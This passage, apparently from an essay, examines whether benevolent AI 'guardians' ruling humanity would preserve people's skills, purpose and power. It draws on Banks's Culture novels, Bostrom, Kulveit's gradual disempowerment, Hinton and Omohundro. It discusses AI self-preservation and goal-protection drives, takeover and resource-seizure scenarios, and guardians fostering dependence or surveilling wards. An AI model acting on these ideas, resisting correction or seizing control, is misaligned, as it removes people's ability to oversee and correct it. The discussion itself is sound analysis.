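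The researchers also looked for evidence that harm had already happened. They found people acting on false beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and taking actions that didn't fit their values in 0.018 per cent. Some people in the second group regretted messages the AI had written, making comments such as "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because someone who regrets taking advice may never go back and tell the AI.

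Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Ratings were well below average where users had acted against their own values, and often said so, but above average where they had adopted a false belief. Users approved of harm they didn't notice, so a guardian that judged its conduct by how satisfied its wards were would miss some of the damage it did.

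Developers often train an AI using a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one such model on 360 artificial conversations that invited disempowering replies. Choosing Claude's replies by the model's scores did not make disempowering ones much more or much less common.

In a separate sample of user-rated conversations, potential disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. This might reflect a change in Claude, in how much people trusted it, or in who left ratings. The study covers only one company's assistant, and two of the four authors work for that company. It also analyzed each conversation separately, so it could not show whether anyone became more dependent over time.

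### Which losses would matter under a guardian?

Sharma and colleagues would count a lost skill as a loss of power only if people needed it to see the world accurately, to know what they value or to act on those values. They wouldn't count it, for example, if someone with GPS could no longer navigate by the stars.

Even the GPS example is less clear under a guardian, because whether a lost skill does harm depends on who controls the substitute and whether people can do without it. A sailor who can't navigate without satellites depends on whoever runs them. This hardly matters while the sailor can switch to another supplier or buy a sextant from someone who knows how to use it. If a guardian runs every satellite and nobody remembers how to navigate by the stars, sailors can't refuse its help and still find their way home.

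A skill is safe to lose if people can still judge the guardian's work, refuse its help or take over from it without that skill. Even handwriting and mental arithmetic may not qualify, because simple skills can be steps towards harder ones, as Liu and colleagues warn. Someone who never masters fractions may never learn algebra, and so may be unable to check a budget or an engineering plan.

Judging the guardian would be the hardest of these abilities to preserve, because the skill required rises with the guardian's own. Shen and Tamkin's results suggest that people who learn with AI get worse at spotting errors in code, which is worrying for those who have to supervise today's systems. But even the programmers who worked without AI might be unable to spot a subtle mistake by a far more capable system. A fully skilled population might be able to judge that kind of guardian's broad results,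 such as whether people are healthy, but not the reasoning behind each decision.

Refusing help depends partly on character, because people who refuse it have to put up with slower work and worse results, at least for a while. The higher skip rates in Liu and colleagues' experiments are weak evidence that easy help makes people less willing to do this, since skipping a fraction problem with no reward for solving it is very different from giving up on one's own government.

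People who wanted to replace the guardian would only have to run hospitals, courts and power stations about as well as humans used to, not as well as the guardian did. A population could keep that level of skill even if the guardian went on improving, as long as enough people practised without help. The colonoscopy results are mildly encouraging, because the Norwegian doctors went back to working alone at roughly their old standard. But those doctors had worked without AI before and may have used it for only a hundred or so procedures, so their experience is weak evidence about people who have never worked without it.

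In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) list "enfeeblement", people's growing dependence on AI for thinking they used to do themselves, among the risks that could gradually undermine human agency. The experiments support the first step toward this, that people who let a machine think for them learn less, but they don't show that the same happens across whole societies. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why nobody can yet tell. Controlled studies can measure learning, but only in small groups. Records of AI use cover far more people, but show them using abilities they already have. Neither can show whether the next generation is acquiring those abilities.

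The comparison with guardianship is weaker still because none of these studies follows people from childhood into old age, let alone across generations. The participants grew up in a world where people did most skilled work, and many of their teachers had learned without AI. Their grandchildren might learn from people who had always relied on machines, and the losses could then be much larger than any experiment has found. The losses could also be smaller, because schools and employers have barely begun to adapt and a guardian that cared about people's skills could offer hints before answers. The available results suggest that hints do much less harm than answers, but that most people would ask for the answer if given the choice.

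## Can life keep its purpose when guardians do everything better?

Suppose a guardian prevented the loss of human skills by giving hints before answers, so that people kept learning to perform surgery and navigate by the stars. They might still ask why they should bother, when the guardian does both better and nobody will ever need them to do either.

In 1987, the Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks began publishing his Culture novels, about people whose guardians do everything better than they can. The novels are the most developed picture of lasting benevolent guardianship, and some of the people building AI admire them. Boucher and McAvan (2026), in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, report that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has called the series "the best picture of a post-AGI future", meaning a future after machines match human intelligence.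 Boucher and McAvan are less keen on the novels, which they think make it seem normal for superintelligent systems to govern on everyone's behalf.

### Life among the Minds

Banks's essay *A Few Notes on the Culture* (1994) explains how his invented society works. The Culture is about nine thousand years old and has some thirty trillion people, most of whom live on vast artificial habitats. Every starship and many habitats have a Mind, an AI far cleverer than any human, which runs everything from transport to factories. Citizens have no money or formal laws, and they don't need to work because machines too simple to be conscious do the drudgery. People study all their lives, travel, play elaborate games and take drugs from glands in their own bodies. If someone commits murder, a drone follows them for the rest of their life to make sure they never kill again.

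The Minds may not have final control. Anyone can call a referendum, and every citizen, human or machine, has one vote. But a machine usually carries out the result, while humans take turns as liaison officers. On a ship, the Mind will "at least pretend to listen" when its guests suggest a detour to watch a supernova. The philosopher Joseph Heath, in *Why the Culture Wins*, assumes that the Minds make all the important decisions. If he is right, the Culture is a guardianship in which the Minds treat humans with unusual courtesy.

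Banks thought the Culture was a good society because nobody in it is exploited, hungry or afraid, and because it fulfils people's wishes, which he saw as one of the highest things a civilisation can do. He also thought it would correct its own mistakes. If citizens can easily change sex, they will drift towards whichever sex has the better time, and the imbalance will show that something is unfair. If most of them choose to spend their lives drugged, that will show that ordinary life needs improving. Banks believed corrections like these had brought the Culture to a steady state that could last for thousands of generations.

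He saw purpose as the weak point. People hate to feel exploited, he wrote, "but they also hate to feel useless", and citizens who did nothing but enjoy themselves would find life slightly empty. The Culture therefore has Contact, a branch that studies less fortunate civilisations and sometimes interferes in their history to improve them. Few citizens ever work for Contact, but the good it does lets the others feel useful too.

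### Needing to be needed

In *Amputation of Destiny* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that this doesn't solve the problem. The Minds don't need the humans, he wrote, "and yet the humans need to be needed." He compared the Culture with C. S. Lewis's Narnia, where four children help the lion Aslan defeat the White Witch, but Aslan defeats her himself and could have led the army without them.

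Yudkowsky would still object to the Minds if they behaved better. In the novels they sometimes use people as pawns, and an admirer might propose a law against it. Yudkowsky instead asks readers to imagine having the same health, wealth, freedom and technology with no Minds around. Anyone who would prefer that world sees the Minds' mere presence as a drawback, even if the Minds never meddle. His imagined opponent protests that nobody could remove the Minds and keep the technology, and he replies that this makes them a necessary evil.

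This complaint differs from Pettit's, which was about a guardian's power to interfere. A Mind that only answered questions and had no power over anyone would pass Pettit's test but could still make people's efforts pointless. Yudkowsky objects to having greater intelligences on the same playing field as people, at least until people have had the chance to grow into Minds themselves. He doesn't mind if such intelligences exist elsewhere in the universe.

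He objects to good works as the answer for two reasons. First, rescuing people ends when no one is left to rescue, so a life that needs it as a justification was not good enough to begin with and ought to change. Second, a Mind could do the rescuing better and faster, which leaves the human rescuers with what he calls "cute little roles".

The second objection applies to being outclassed by Minds, but not to being outclassed by a colleague, which people already live with. A competent nurse is still useful when better nurses exist, because the better nurses are busy with other patients. Minds are never too busy, so being outclassed by them does make a person's help unnecessary.

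The thought experiment can't show how serious the loss is. Someone could agree that the Minds make human effort less meaningful and still accept them in exchange for an end to cancer and war.

### Pets and missionaries

Banks wrote that the humans on a Culture starship have a status "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". Some readers take "pets" literally. They think the Minds lavish treats on the humans, keep them away from anything important, and have probably shaped their characters. They point out that nobody among the Culture's thirty trillion people seems to have raised an army of clones, though the technology exists to grow children outside the body. This is weak evidence that the Minds shaped human characters, since Banks may not have wanted to write that story. But Heath quotes a passage from the novel *Use of Weapons* that supports the comparison to pets. In it, a visitor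 reflects that the Culture had no reason to breed humans for strength or intelligence, which machines supply more efficiently, so it bred them for pleasure.

A well-kept dog does not mind being useless, and people with different emotions might not either. Yudkowsky mentions that new human-level minds could be given an emotional makeup that let them live beside superintelligences without being bothered by it. If a guardian changed existing people in this way, it would end their loss of purpose by replacing the sort of person who feels it.

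Heath thinks Contact also spreads the Culture, a role its supporters don't see. In the past, he argues, cultures spread largely because they helped societies to feed, defend and govern themselves, as Roman law did. Once machines have solved those problems everywhere, cultures can compete only on how contagious they are. The Culture is very contagious because converting others gives its citizens a purpose. In his view, hobbies don't matter enough to give a life meaning, because a person could give one up and nothing would change. Contact's work does matter, and whenever it helps the "good guys" win on some backward planet, it turns another society into something like the Culture.

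Banks wrote that Contact tries to avoid making miniature Cultures and wants other civilisations to develop in their own way. He is describing an intention and Heath an effect, so both could be right. In an interview with Roberts (2014), Banks conceded that the Culture at its worst resembles the lady of the manor taking bread to the villagers, though he thought that better than nothing.

Contact would do little to help people on Earth find purpose. It depends on strangers who are worse off, and a guardian looking after all of humanity would leave none within reach, so people would have to find their purposes among themselves.

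### What Bostrom thinks would be left

Nick Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* (2024) is about whether human life could keep its purpose in a "solved world", where technology can do practically anything. It distinguishes two ways people might become redundant there.

In shallow redundancy, machines do all paid work better and more cheaply. Bostrom thinks people could cope by learning to live well at leisure, through pursuits such as art, sport, conversation and food. Hammerton (2024), reviewing *Deep Utopia*, finds this part persuasive.

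Deep redundancy affects leisure too. People jog partly to get fit, but tiny machines might condition their bodies while they sleep. They study languages partly to speak them, but an AI might write the knowledge straight into their brains. Many pastimes have a practical aim, and people who could get the result by asking for it may lose interest in the activity.

In *The path to utopia* (2024), an episode of the Clearer Thinking podcast, Bostrom discusses what people would still have. He starts with pleasure, which he thinks people dismiss too quickly, and adds richer experiences such as contemplating beauty or understanding deep truths. None of these requires people to do anything. For activity, he turns to artificial purposes, which are goals people set themselves so that they have something to pursue.

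Games are the clearest example of a purpose that people could keep. The philosopher Bernard Suits, in *The Grasshopper* (1978), argued that playing a game means choosing to take on unnecessary obstacles. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole but wants to get it there with a club, and no guardian can do that for the golfer, however well it plays. Suits thought that Utopia would be based on plenty, as existing societies are based on scarcity, and that its main institutions would foster sport and other games. The history of Go offers some support, since players kept competing, and improved, after programs became unbeatable.

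Heath would reply that games remain optional. Scott Alexander raises a different difficulty in his *Book Review* of *Deep Utopia*, which is that sport depends on ignorance. If science fully understood genes and training, a computer could predict what each weightlifter would lift in two years, and the gold medal would go to whoever skipped the fewest training sessions. This seems right about weightlifting but less so about football, where a gust of wind can decide a match.

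Alexander prefers an idea that Bostrom mentions only in passing, which is to have places where the guardian's help is unavailable, so that a climber who falls really can die. But he sees a problem with this too, because a climber lying in a crevasse may shout that he has changed his mind, and a guardian that wants people to fare well would find it hard to leave him there. If everyone knows the guardian will come, the danger isn't real.

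Bostrom also thinks that some purposes would be real rather than invented. Suppose Anna wants Ben to be happy, and Ben wants Anna to do a certain thing herself. Then Anna has a reason to do it that she can't delegate. Alexander finds this gimmicky, and imagines one person vowing to be miserable unless another climbs Everest. A less contrived example is a couple who ask a friend to speak at their wedding. They may be disappointed to find that an AI wrote the speech, even if it is a good one. Traditions can work the same way, because a family that sent robots to perform its rituals would not be keeping up the tradition.

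Philosophers disagree about whether lives built on these things would be meaningful. According to Thaddeus Metz, meaning requires a person to produce something of value, which people in a solved world might no longer be able to do. Bostrom suggests that loving and appreciating what is good may be enough. Hammerton points out that Bostrom doesn't defend this against rival theories, or say how much pleasure would make up for how much lost meaning. Bostrom accepts that people might have to give up some of their values.

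### Raising a child

Parenthood is a good test because many people would name it as the thing they are most needed for. A guardian might be able to bring up a five-year-old girl better than her father could. The Independent quotes Bostrom's suggestion that you might then be "slightly harming your child whenever you indulged in some DIY parenting." Arena Magazine's *a solved world* describes the AI nanny in Bostrom's book as also emotionally responsive and even "flawed in all the right ways".

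The father does much of what he does for its results. He wants his daughter to eat properly, learn to read and get over her ear infections. If the guardian could teach her to read by spring, and the father would need until the following winter, then her need to read is no longer a reason for him to teach her. He can still do it because he enjoys it, but then she learns to read later for the sake of his enjoyment.

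Other things the daughter wants have to come from her father. She wants him in the audience when she plays a tree in the school play, and a more appreciative spectator could not replace him. She wants to hear from him what he did when he was five. Alexander's complaint doesn't apply to these wishes, because nobody invented them to give the father something to do. They also answer Heath, because it would matter to her if he stopped coming. And they are an exception to Yudkowsky's claim that a Mind could do everything better, since a Mind could not do these things as her father.

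But the child's wishes depend partly on who has cared for her, since children tend to call at night for whoever usually comes. If the guardian has fed, taught and comforted her since birth, she may call for the guardian, and her father will have lost that purpose too. Something similar may already be happening among adults. Spencer Greenberg, the host of Clearer Thinking, has a friend who would still rather discuss her problems with him than with an AI, but prefers the AI to some of her other friends. Bostrom replied that a generation raised with AI companions might regard their parents' preference for humans as a hang-up.

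The father therefore has to keep doing some of the ordinary work that the guardian does better if he is to remain someone his daughter wants. That needn't be unfair to her. Few people today think that a middling parent should give up a child to the best carer in the street. A slower start at reading seems acceptable in exchange for a father who knows her well, but a missed case of meningitis does not. A sensible guardian might let him teach her to read and look after her most nights, and step in when a mistake would be serious. He would have a real purpose, though a smaller one than parents used to have, because her life would never depend on him.

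Calum Chace, another reviewer of the book, notes that parenting also couldn't fill the very long lives that people might have by then. Eighteen years spent raising one child is more than a fifth of an eighty-year life, but only about a twentieth of a life as long as those in the Culture.

Public work does worse on the same test. A patient wants to recover and may not care who operates, and a bridge is no better for having a human designer. If this is right, guardianship would remove most public purposes but leave many private ones.

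Politics could be an exception. Alexander notes that even a solved world would have open questions, such as whether to allow climbing zones where no rescue comes. A guardian may know far better than the townspeople how to build a sea wall, but it is partly up to them to decide whether they would rather keep their beach. As Mill argued, though, most people will take the trouble to think such a question through only if their conclusion affects what happens.

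### Would people without a purpose disappear?

Loss of purpose could lead to extinction if it made people stop having children. By convention, each person in the Culture gives birth to one child, which is possible because anyone can become female. That would keep each generation about as large as the last, and Banks says the population grows slowly. Small changes in the birth rate add up over time. If each generation on Earth were a tenth smaller than the one before, the population would fall from eight billion to one in about 216 generations, or roughly 6,500 years.

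It is unclear whether a sense of pointlessness would lower birth rates. Commenters on Heath's essay disagreed about whether births would fall at all. One expected liberal societies like the Culture to have too few children and to be overtaken by groups like the Amish, who reject liberal values and have large families. Another replied that people have few children now because having them is such a burden on women, and that abundance would remove that burden. If the first commenter is right, the decline would correct itself, as long as children from large families also have large families. And if raising a child is one of the few purposes left, people might want more children than they do now.

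Chosen death is less likely to lead to humanity's replacement than it seems. Citizens of the Culture live for three and a half to four centuries, then age and die. They could choose immortality, but most think death gives a life its shape. Yudkowsky can't see why they would choose to die, and suspects it is connected to how they never seem to get any smarter. Even if they die because they have run out of things to live for, the population survives as long as each of them leaves a child. Some citizens choose Storage instead, and sleep for a century or until something interesting happens. If everyone did that, humanity would still exist, but it would have left all its affairs to the Minds.

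Whole civilisations can leave too. In the novels, advanced societies can "sublime", or abandon the material universe for another form of existence. Banks told Roberts that the Culture has put this off to stay and do good, because it considers subliming selfish. If it ran out of people to help, it would lose its reason to stay. Real people have no known way to sublime, but they could leave in a more ordinary way. When the Culture voted to go to war, the ships and habitats that disagreed broke away, and many never came back. Wards who left a guardian in the same way could govern themselves again, which might restore humanity's role.

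If people lose their purpose, humanity will most likely survive but lose its role. Someone who believes that nothing they do makes a difference has little reason to sit on a council or ask the guardians to return the courts to human control. Mill described the opposite order, in which people lose their say first and their interest afterwards. Each loss could make the other worse, but they can also occur separately. The father might live contentedly in a society where people decide nothing, while someone in a fully self-governing society might find life pointless.

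Unhappiness gives people a reason to change things. Banks relied on this when he supposed that a society full of drugged citizens would notice and improve itself. But in Bostrom's solved world, people can edit their own feelings. Chace recalls one of Bostrom's examples, Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* who rewires his brain to take great joy in carving chair legs and makes hundreds of thousands of them. He never feels bored, even though his life is extremely boring. A guardian could offer its wards the same relief out of kindness, and those who accepted would have no complaint that might lead them to ask for anything back.

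## Why would guardians go on caring for people they do not need?

Rulers have seldom looked after their people out of kindness alone. They needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gave people bargaining power. A guardian whose machines did all the work would need none of these, so people would have only its goodwill to rely on. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of what happens when that need disappears. It is about ordinary firms and governments, but much of its argument also applies to guardians.

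### How being useful has protected people

Gradual disempowerment is the step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as machines take over the work that gave people that influence. Kulveit and colleagues start by claiming that these systems serve people fairly well at present, though nothing guarantees this. People influence them on purpose when they vote, strike or boycott a company. People also influence them without trying, because the systems can't run without people. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because it has never been absent.

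In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP, and labour has received about 60 per cent of GDP for over a century. Firms sell coffee because people have money to buy it, and people have money mainly because firms need their work. If machines do the work more cheaply, wages disappear and firms start producing for whoever still has money. A firm that keeps its human staff risks losing business to one that doesn't. People also stop training for jobs they expect machines to take, which speeds up the change.

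Governments need people too. Rentier states, which live on oil or similar income rather than taxes on their citizens, tend to answer less to those citizens, and a state that lived on taxes from AI companies would be in a similar position. If machines also did the policing, no officer would be left to refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

Culture is the least obvious case. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruins its followers tends to die out with them. That limit weakens once AIs can create ideas and spread them among themselves. Kulveit and colleagues see an early example in "Sydney", an erratic and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts ended up in the training data of later models, and other companies' models can now reproduce the character after a few lines of prompting.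 Sydney did little harm, but it lasted partly because machines can reproduce it with so little prompting.

Losses in one domain then speed up losses in the others. A company that grows rich from automation can lobby for laws that favour more of it and pay for advertising that makes people like it. Even remedies can backfire. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, it replaces the lost wages, but citizens then depend on a state that no longer needs their taxes, and their income lasts only as long as the state is willing to keep paying it.

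Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in two ways. In absolute disempowerment, people can't afford food or land because machines outbid them. In relative disempowerment, they may be richer than ever but have less and less influence over what happens.

### The same argument with a kind guardian

Whatever a guardian's motives, people would lose their bargaining power under it. They could not put pressure on it by striking if its power stations ran without workers, or by withholding taxes if it collected none.

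The later steps depend more on indifference. In the argument, firms and governments go along with the change because rivals would otherwise overtake them. A single guardian with final control has no rivals, so it could pay people an income, set farmland aside for them, and shut down any market that priced them out of food. Absolute disempowerment would therefore happen only if the guardian failed or stopped caring.

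Several guardians might not be so free to be generous. Suppose two guardians start out the same size, earn a return of 10 per cent a year, and reinvest whatever they don't spend on their wards. One spends 5 per cent of its income on its wards and the other 1 per cent. After a century, the one that spends less is about 44 per cent larger than the other. If size matters in disputes between them, the more generous guardian has a reason to cut back, even though neither wishes anyone harm. Kulveit and colleagues argue similarly that AI in general could lead a civilisation to drift away from human interests while each system does what it was asked to do. Kind guardians would have to agree not to compete in this way.

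Relative disempowerment is harder to rule out, because a kind guardian might not see anything wrong with it. Suppose every generation human incomes double while the whole economy, including the guardian's own projects, grows tenfold. After five generations people are 32 times richer, but their share of the economy has fallen from 100 per cent to about 0.03 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and traditions are in some ways livelier than ever, but who have little influence over the states they live in.

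The warning about remedies that backfire applies more strongly to a guardian than to any government. When a state grows too powerful, its citizens can try to use markets or culture against it. If a guardian has taken charge of the state, markets and culture to protect people, they have none of these left to use against it.

### Would people resist?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks people are likely to resist before things go this far. He objects that the feedback loops in such scenarios only ever make matters worse, as if societies would watch their own decline and do nothing. As examples of resistance, he cites the Luddites, who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812; the labourers who smashed threshing machines in the 1830s; and the Hollywood writers who demanded protection from AI in 2023. He also expects the outcome to vary between regions, because Europe,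 China and the United States have very different institutions.

Jedlička's "social singularity" is the point at which people react so strongly to the mere expectation of superintelligence that they redirect its development. The reaction could be a ban, or open conflict between people whose livelihoods depend on AI and people it has displaced.

The charge of passivity is a little too strong. Kulveit and colleagues recommend taxes on AI revenue and compulsory human oversight of critical decisions, which somebody would have to campaign for. They also consider whether people would notice the danger and coordinate against it, but they argue that each domain people might use for defence is under pressure from the others, and that automated policing could stop a revolt before it began. Jedlička accepts that some paths could still end in disempowerment, that events might follow the gradual scenario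 for a long time before any eruption, and that a sufficiently advanced AI might see unrest coming.

His examples also come from societies whose rulers and employers needed the protesters, and a strike works by withholding something the other side needs. His critique is therefore most convincing about the years before guardians take over, when people could still refuse to build them. Afterwards, protest could work only if the guardian cared what people wanted or had promised to give way.

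It is also unclear whether wards would protest. Jedlička writes that people who feel someone is taking away a freedom often fight to get it back, which psychologists call reactance, but that people also grow attached to whoever looks after them. He cites an experiment by Nozawa and colleagues in which children bonded within days with robots that couldn't speak, and turned to them for security when their mothers were away. Wards who had known a guardian since infancy might be especially quick to defend it.

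### Hinton's mothers

If people can't make themselves necessary, the alternative is a guardian whose care doesn't depend on their being useful. Hinton means this kind of care when he talks about maternal instincts. He expects any capable AI agent to acquire two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control (quoted in Futurism's *Mommy Issues*). He doesn't think such systems can be kept submissive because, Egan reports, he expects them to be clever enough to get around any restriction. The only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one is a baby and its mother, who cares for the baby even though it can't pay or threaten her.

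Hinton had held this view for only a few months when Zhao (2025) interviewed him that December. At a conference in Toronto in spring 2026, he added that AIs should care more about people than about themselves, and that only caring AIs could protect people from rogue ones. According to BetaKit, he called the proposal "the best I can do here, so far".

That October, at the Starmus science festival in Tenerife, he addressed the problem of an AI that can rewrite its own code. According to ABC Color, he argued that a mother may long to sleep when her baby cries, but she wouldn't want to lose the instinct that wakes her, because she knows the baby would suffer. In the same way, a guardian that cared about people would have a reason to keep caring. This is a good argument that the guardian wouldn't deliberately remove the instinct, but it doesn't cover changes the guardian fails to notice, which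 are part of the problem of keeping values fixed over thousands of years.

The obvious objection is that nobody knows how to make a guardian care. Entrepreneur reports that Hinton admits he doesn't know how, and IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) notes that researchers have no reliable way to make a superintelligence put human safety first. This is a strong reason not to build one yet, but it matters less to what would happen if a guardian did start out kind.

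A deeper objection is that an AI would lack what keeps a mother caring for her child, unless someone supplied a substitute. Hinton himself says that mothers have both biological wiring and social pressure behind them, according to TMTPost's *'Godfather of AI' Warns Superintelligence May Wipe Out Humanity Without "Maternal Instincts"*. An AI's care could still be as strong as a mother's, since a feeling doesn't have to come from hormones to be effective. But evolution has maintained maternal care because neglected children are less likely to survive and have children of their own, and a neglectful mother may also face her neighbours' disapproval. A guardian that neglected its wards would face neither consequence. It could go on copying itself without them, and the energy saved by neglecting them would leave it slightly more for copying.

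The word "controlled" is also misleading. A crying baby can make its mother come, but it can't decide what she does when she arrives. If it is crying because she took away a knife, she won't give the knife back. The mother keeps final control, which makes her a guardian rather than a servant. Hinton seems happy with this. TechCentral.ie (2026) quotes him as preferring AI mothers to AI assistants because "you can't fire your mother".

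However, most children do something close to firing their mother when they grow up, move out and ignore her advice. A good mother spends about eighteen years preparing them for this. Hinton wrote on one of his slides in Toronto that AI should want people to realise "their full but rather limited potential", which suggests that people would develop as far as they can but never be able to manage alone. Someone could accept his account of maternal love and still object that it covers only the first few years. A guardian that loved people as mothers love their grown-up children would sometimes have to let them leave.

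### What it costs to spare the Earth

Even weak goodwill might last if acting on it cost almost nothing. A very advanced guardian could collect most of the Sun's energy with structures in space, and the Earth intercepts only a tiny part of it. The fraction is the area of the Earth's disc divided by the area of a sphere around the Sun at the Earth's distance:

πr² / 4πd² = (6.4 × 10⁶ m)² / (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹ m)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

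Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the sun's output. A guardian with access to the rest could leave people all of their sunlight and give up a smaller share of its resources than a person with a million dollars who gave away a tenth of a cent.

Keeping people alive takes far less than that. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion bodies need 800 gigawatts, about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. If everyone used 10 kilowatts for heating, transport and everything else, the total would be about one part in 2,000.

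How much a guardian gives up by leaving the Earth to people depends on what else it owns. Before it has built anything in space, the Earth is all it has, so it would be giving up everything. The sacrifice is therefore greatest near the beginning, but that is also when the guardian's original goodwill has had the least time to fade.

How much a guardian would have to give up also depends on how many people there are. If the population doubled every century and each person kept the same amount of sunlight, people would need the Sun's whole output after 31 doublings, or about 3,100 years. A guardian could promise to leave humanity the Earth and give up little, but a promise to provide for any number of people could eventually take everything it had.

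Finally, the guardian may want the Sun's mass as well as its light. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years of the Earth, and that this mass is useful for making computers. Leaving the star intact could mean giving up much more than one part in two billion. The guardian might offer to take the Sun apart and light the Earth artificially. People would still have daylight, but they would depend on the guardian for that too.

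### How much care is enough?

Yudkowsky argues that the size of the solar system would not by itself lead superintelligences to leave humanity alone, though some people infer from figures like these that it would. He makes the argument in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. He compares the fraction of the Sun's light that reaches Earth to about 77 dollars of Bernard Arnault's 170 billion. Arnault can easily afford to send a stranger 77 dollars, but he won't do it unless he wants to.

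People also couldn't count on buying their sunlight. Two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, trading hot dogs for buns cuts the more productive country's work from 26 hours to 25 and the other's from 50 to 45. But the calculation assumes that both countries go on existing. It doesn't show that the stronger one gains more from trading than from taking the weaker one's land, and Yudkowsky notes that European settlers often took the land. People could keep their sunlight by trade alone only if they used it to make something that a superintelligence valued more than anything it could make with the same light.

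Yudkowsky limits his conclusion to superintelligences that "don't care about you". He adds that the size of the solar system would hardly matter to the outcome if a superintelligence did care, since it could keep everyone alive on a fraction of the sunlight that falls on the Earth. His argument therefore doesn't rule out guardianship as such. It leaves open whether a guardian that cared only slightly, perhaps after its concern had faded for a long time, would care enough to keep people alive.

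A guardian that cares only slightly about people could leave them with nothing or with more than enough, depending on how it weighs them against its other aims. Suppose it gives people a weight of one in a billion. If the value of each aim rises in direct proportion to the resources the guardian gives it, the guardian will put everything into whichever aim yields more value per unit. People will get nothing unless a unit used for them does about a billion times as much good as a unit used elsewhere. If instead each doubling of an aim's resources adds the same amount of value, the guardian does best by giving each aim a share equal to its weight. People would then get a billionth of the Sun's output, which is more than twice what the Earth receives now.

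Human welfare behaves more like the second case, because the first gigawatts keep people alive and later ones give them bigger houses. This is encouraging about extinction, but the guardian would have to care about the right thing. Yudkowsky remarks that even if Arnault spent his whole fortune on random things, 77 dollars at a time, he would be very unlikely to pay for any particular one. Likewise, a guardian that cared slightly about a great many things might not care about humans at all. Or it might care that humans exist, and satisfy that wish by keeping ten thousand of them in a comfortable habitat. Their bodies would need about a megawatt, and the guardian could use the rest of the Earth for something else.

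Abundant sunlight does even less to protect people's role. Keeping human surgeons in practice takes very little energy, but more patients die than if the guardians operated, and owning the rest of the Sun's output does not prevent those deaths. Guardians who care enough to keep people alive might therefore not care enough to leave them in charge of anything, or might be too worried about their safety to do so.

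### Why a kind guardian might prefer helpless wards

A guardian that doesn't need people might still find their dependence convenient. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to like AI officials partly because officials that stay under control won't build their own power bases or refuse orders on principle. A guardian could prefer wards who can't organise anything without its help for similar reasons. Hinton has warned, according to TechCentral.ie, that a superintelligence could manage people as an adult manages a three-year-old, by offering sweets. This is much easier with people who lack an adult's money and independence.

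Selfish reasons of this kind should be weak in a benevolent guardian. Oberman's adviser made people dependent because it wanted their approval, but a guardian that wants people to do well could do without their approval. Benevolence can also be a reason to keep people dependent, though, because capable people are dangerous to one another. If advanced technology gave each of eight billion people a one-in-a-trillion chance every year of causing a global catastrophe, the total risk would be about 0.8 per cent a year, or about 55 per cent over a century. A guardian could bring that risk close to zero by making sure nobody understood biology well enough to design a pathogen, and it would be acting entirely for the sake of the people in its care.

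A guardian with ample resources could instead let people keep their knowledge and handle the extra trouble they cause. It could watch for dangerous work, stockpile vaccines and filter the air in every building. Human parents often lack this choice. A father puts his son in a playpen while he cooks because he can't watch the child and the stove at once. A guardian with a billion times the energy its wards use could watch everyone, so it would have much less excuse for restricting them. But total surveillance would make it very hard for wards to organise against the guardian, even if they kept all their skills.

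Maternal instincts could give a guardian another motive for care. Yudkowsky complained that the humans in the Culture need to be needed, and a guardian modelled on a mother might too. If its designers trained it to find satisfaction in answering cries for help, it would have a reason to prefer people who often needed help to people who had learned to cope. To avoid this, designers would have to make it care about how people fare rather than about looking after them, but both motives would produce much the same behaviour while people are helpless.

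A guardian also has reason to want capable wards, who could correct its mistakes about what is good for them and take over if it broke down. How much weight it gives this depends on how likely it thinks it is to be mistaken. A guardian that has been right about nearly everything for five hundred years may think a mistake very unlikely.

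## Can guardians' values stay fixed for thousands of years?

Hinton's point that a mother wouldn't want to lose the instinct that wakes her is a special case of an older argument about machines. In *The basic AI drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that almost every advanced AI would protect its goals from modification. The argument doesn't depend on what the goals are, so if it works, it applies to kind goals as well as greedy ones.

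### Why an agent would protect its goals

An agent that plans ahead judges every possible action by its current goals, including the action of changing those goals. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) describes an agent that loves books until a mutation, or a suggestion from an arsonist, gives it the goal of burning them. Before the change, the agent can foresee that it would burn books, which is a disaster by its current standards, so it has a reason to prevent the change.

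Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls the motive to keep one's final goals unchanged "goal-content integrity" and considers it in one sense more basic than survival. Software can copy itself or move to another machine, so a guardian loses little by shutting down if its successor has the same final goals. Bostrom restricts the argument to final goals. A guardian that found a better way to keep people healthy could close all its hospitals without changing its final goal.

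In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to ask whether a superintelligence with desires drawn at random from all possible desires would be more likely than chance to choose certain acts, meaning a probability above 1/n when it has n options. Gallow finds no such bias towards survival or collecting resources, but does find one towards preserving desires. Even this has exceptions. For example, an agent that wants to press a certain button as often as possible can't pursue that goal without giving it up if pressing the button replaces the desire with a desire to press a different one.

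Bostrom lists some less contrived exceptions, and two of them could matter a good deal for guardians. Other people may have preferences about an agent's goals, so a guardian that wants to please its wards might change its values at their request. If every generation asked for a small change, the guardian's values would change along with the wards' own. An agent may also discard part of its goals when storing or processing that part takes more resources than it is worth. A guardian with a long set of principles about when to hand power back to people may discard them for this reason if nobody has asked for power back in three thousand years.

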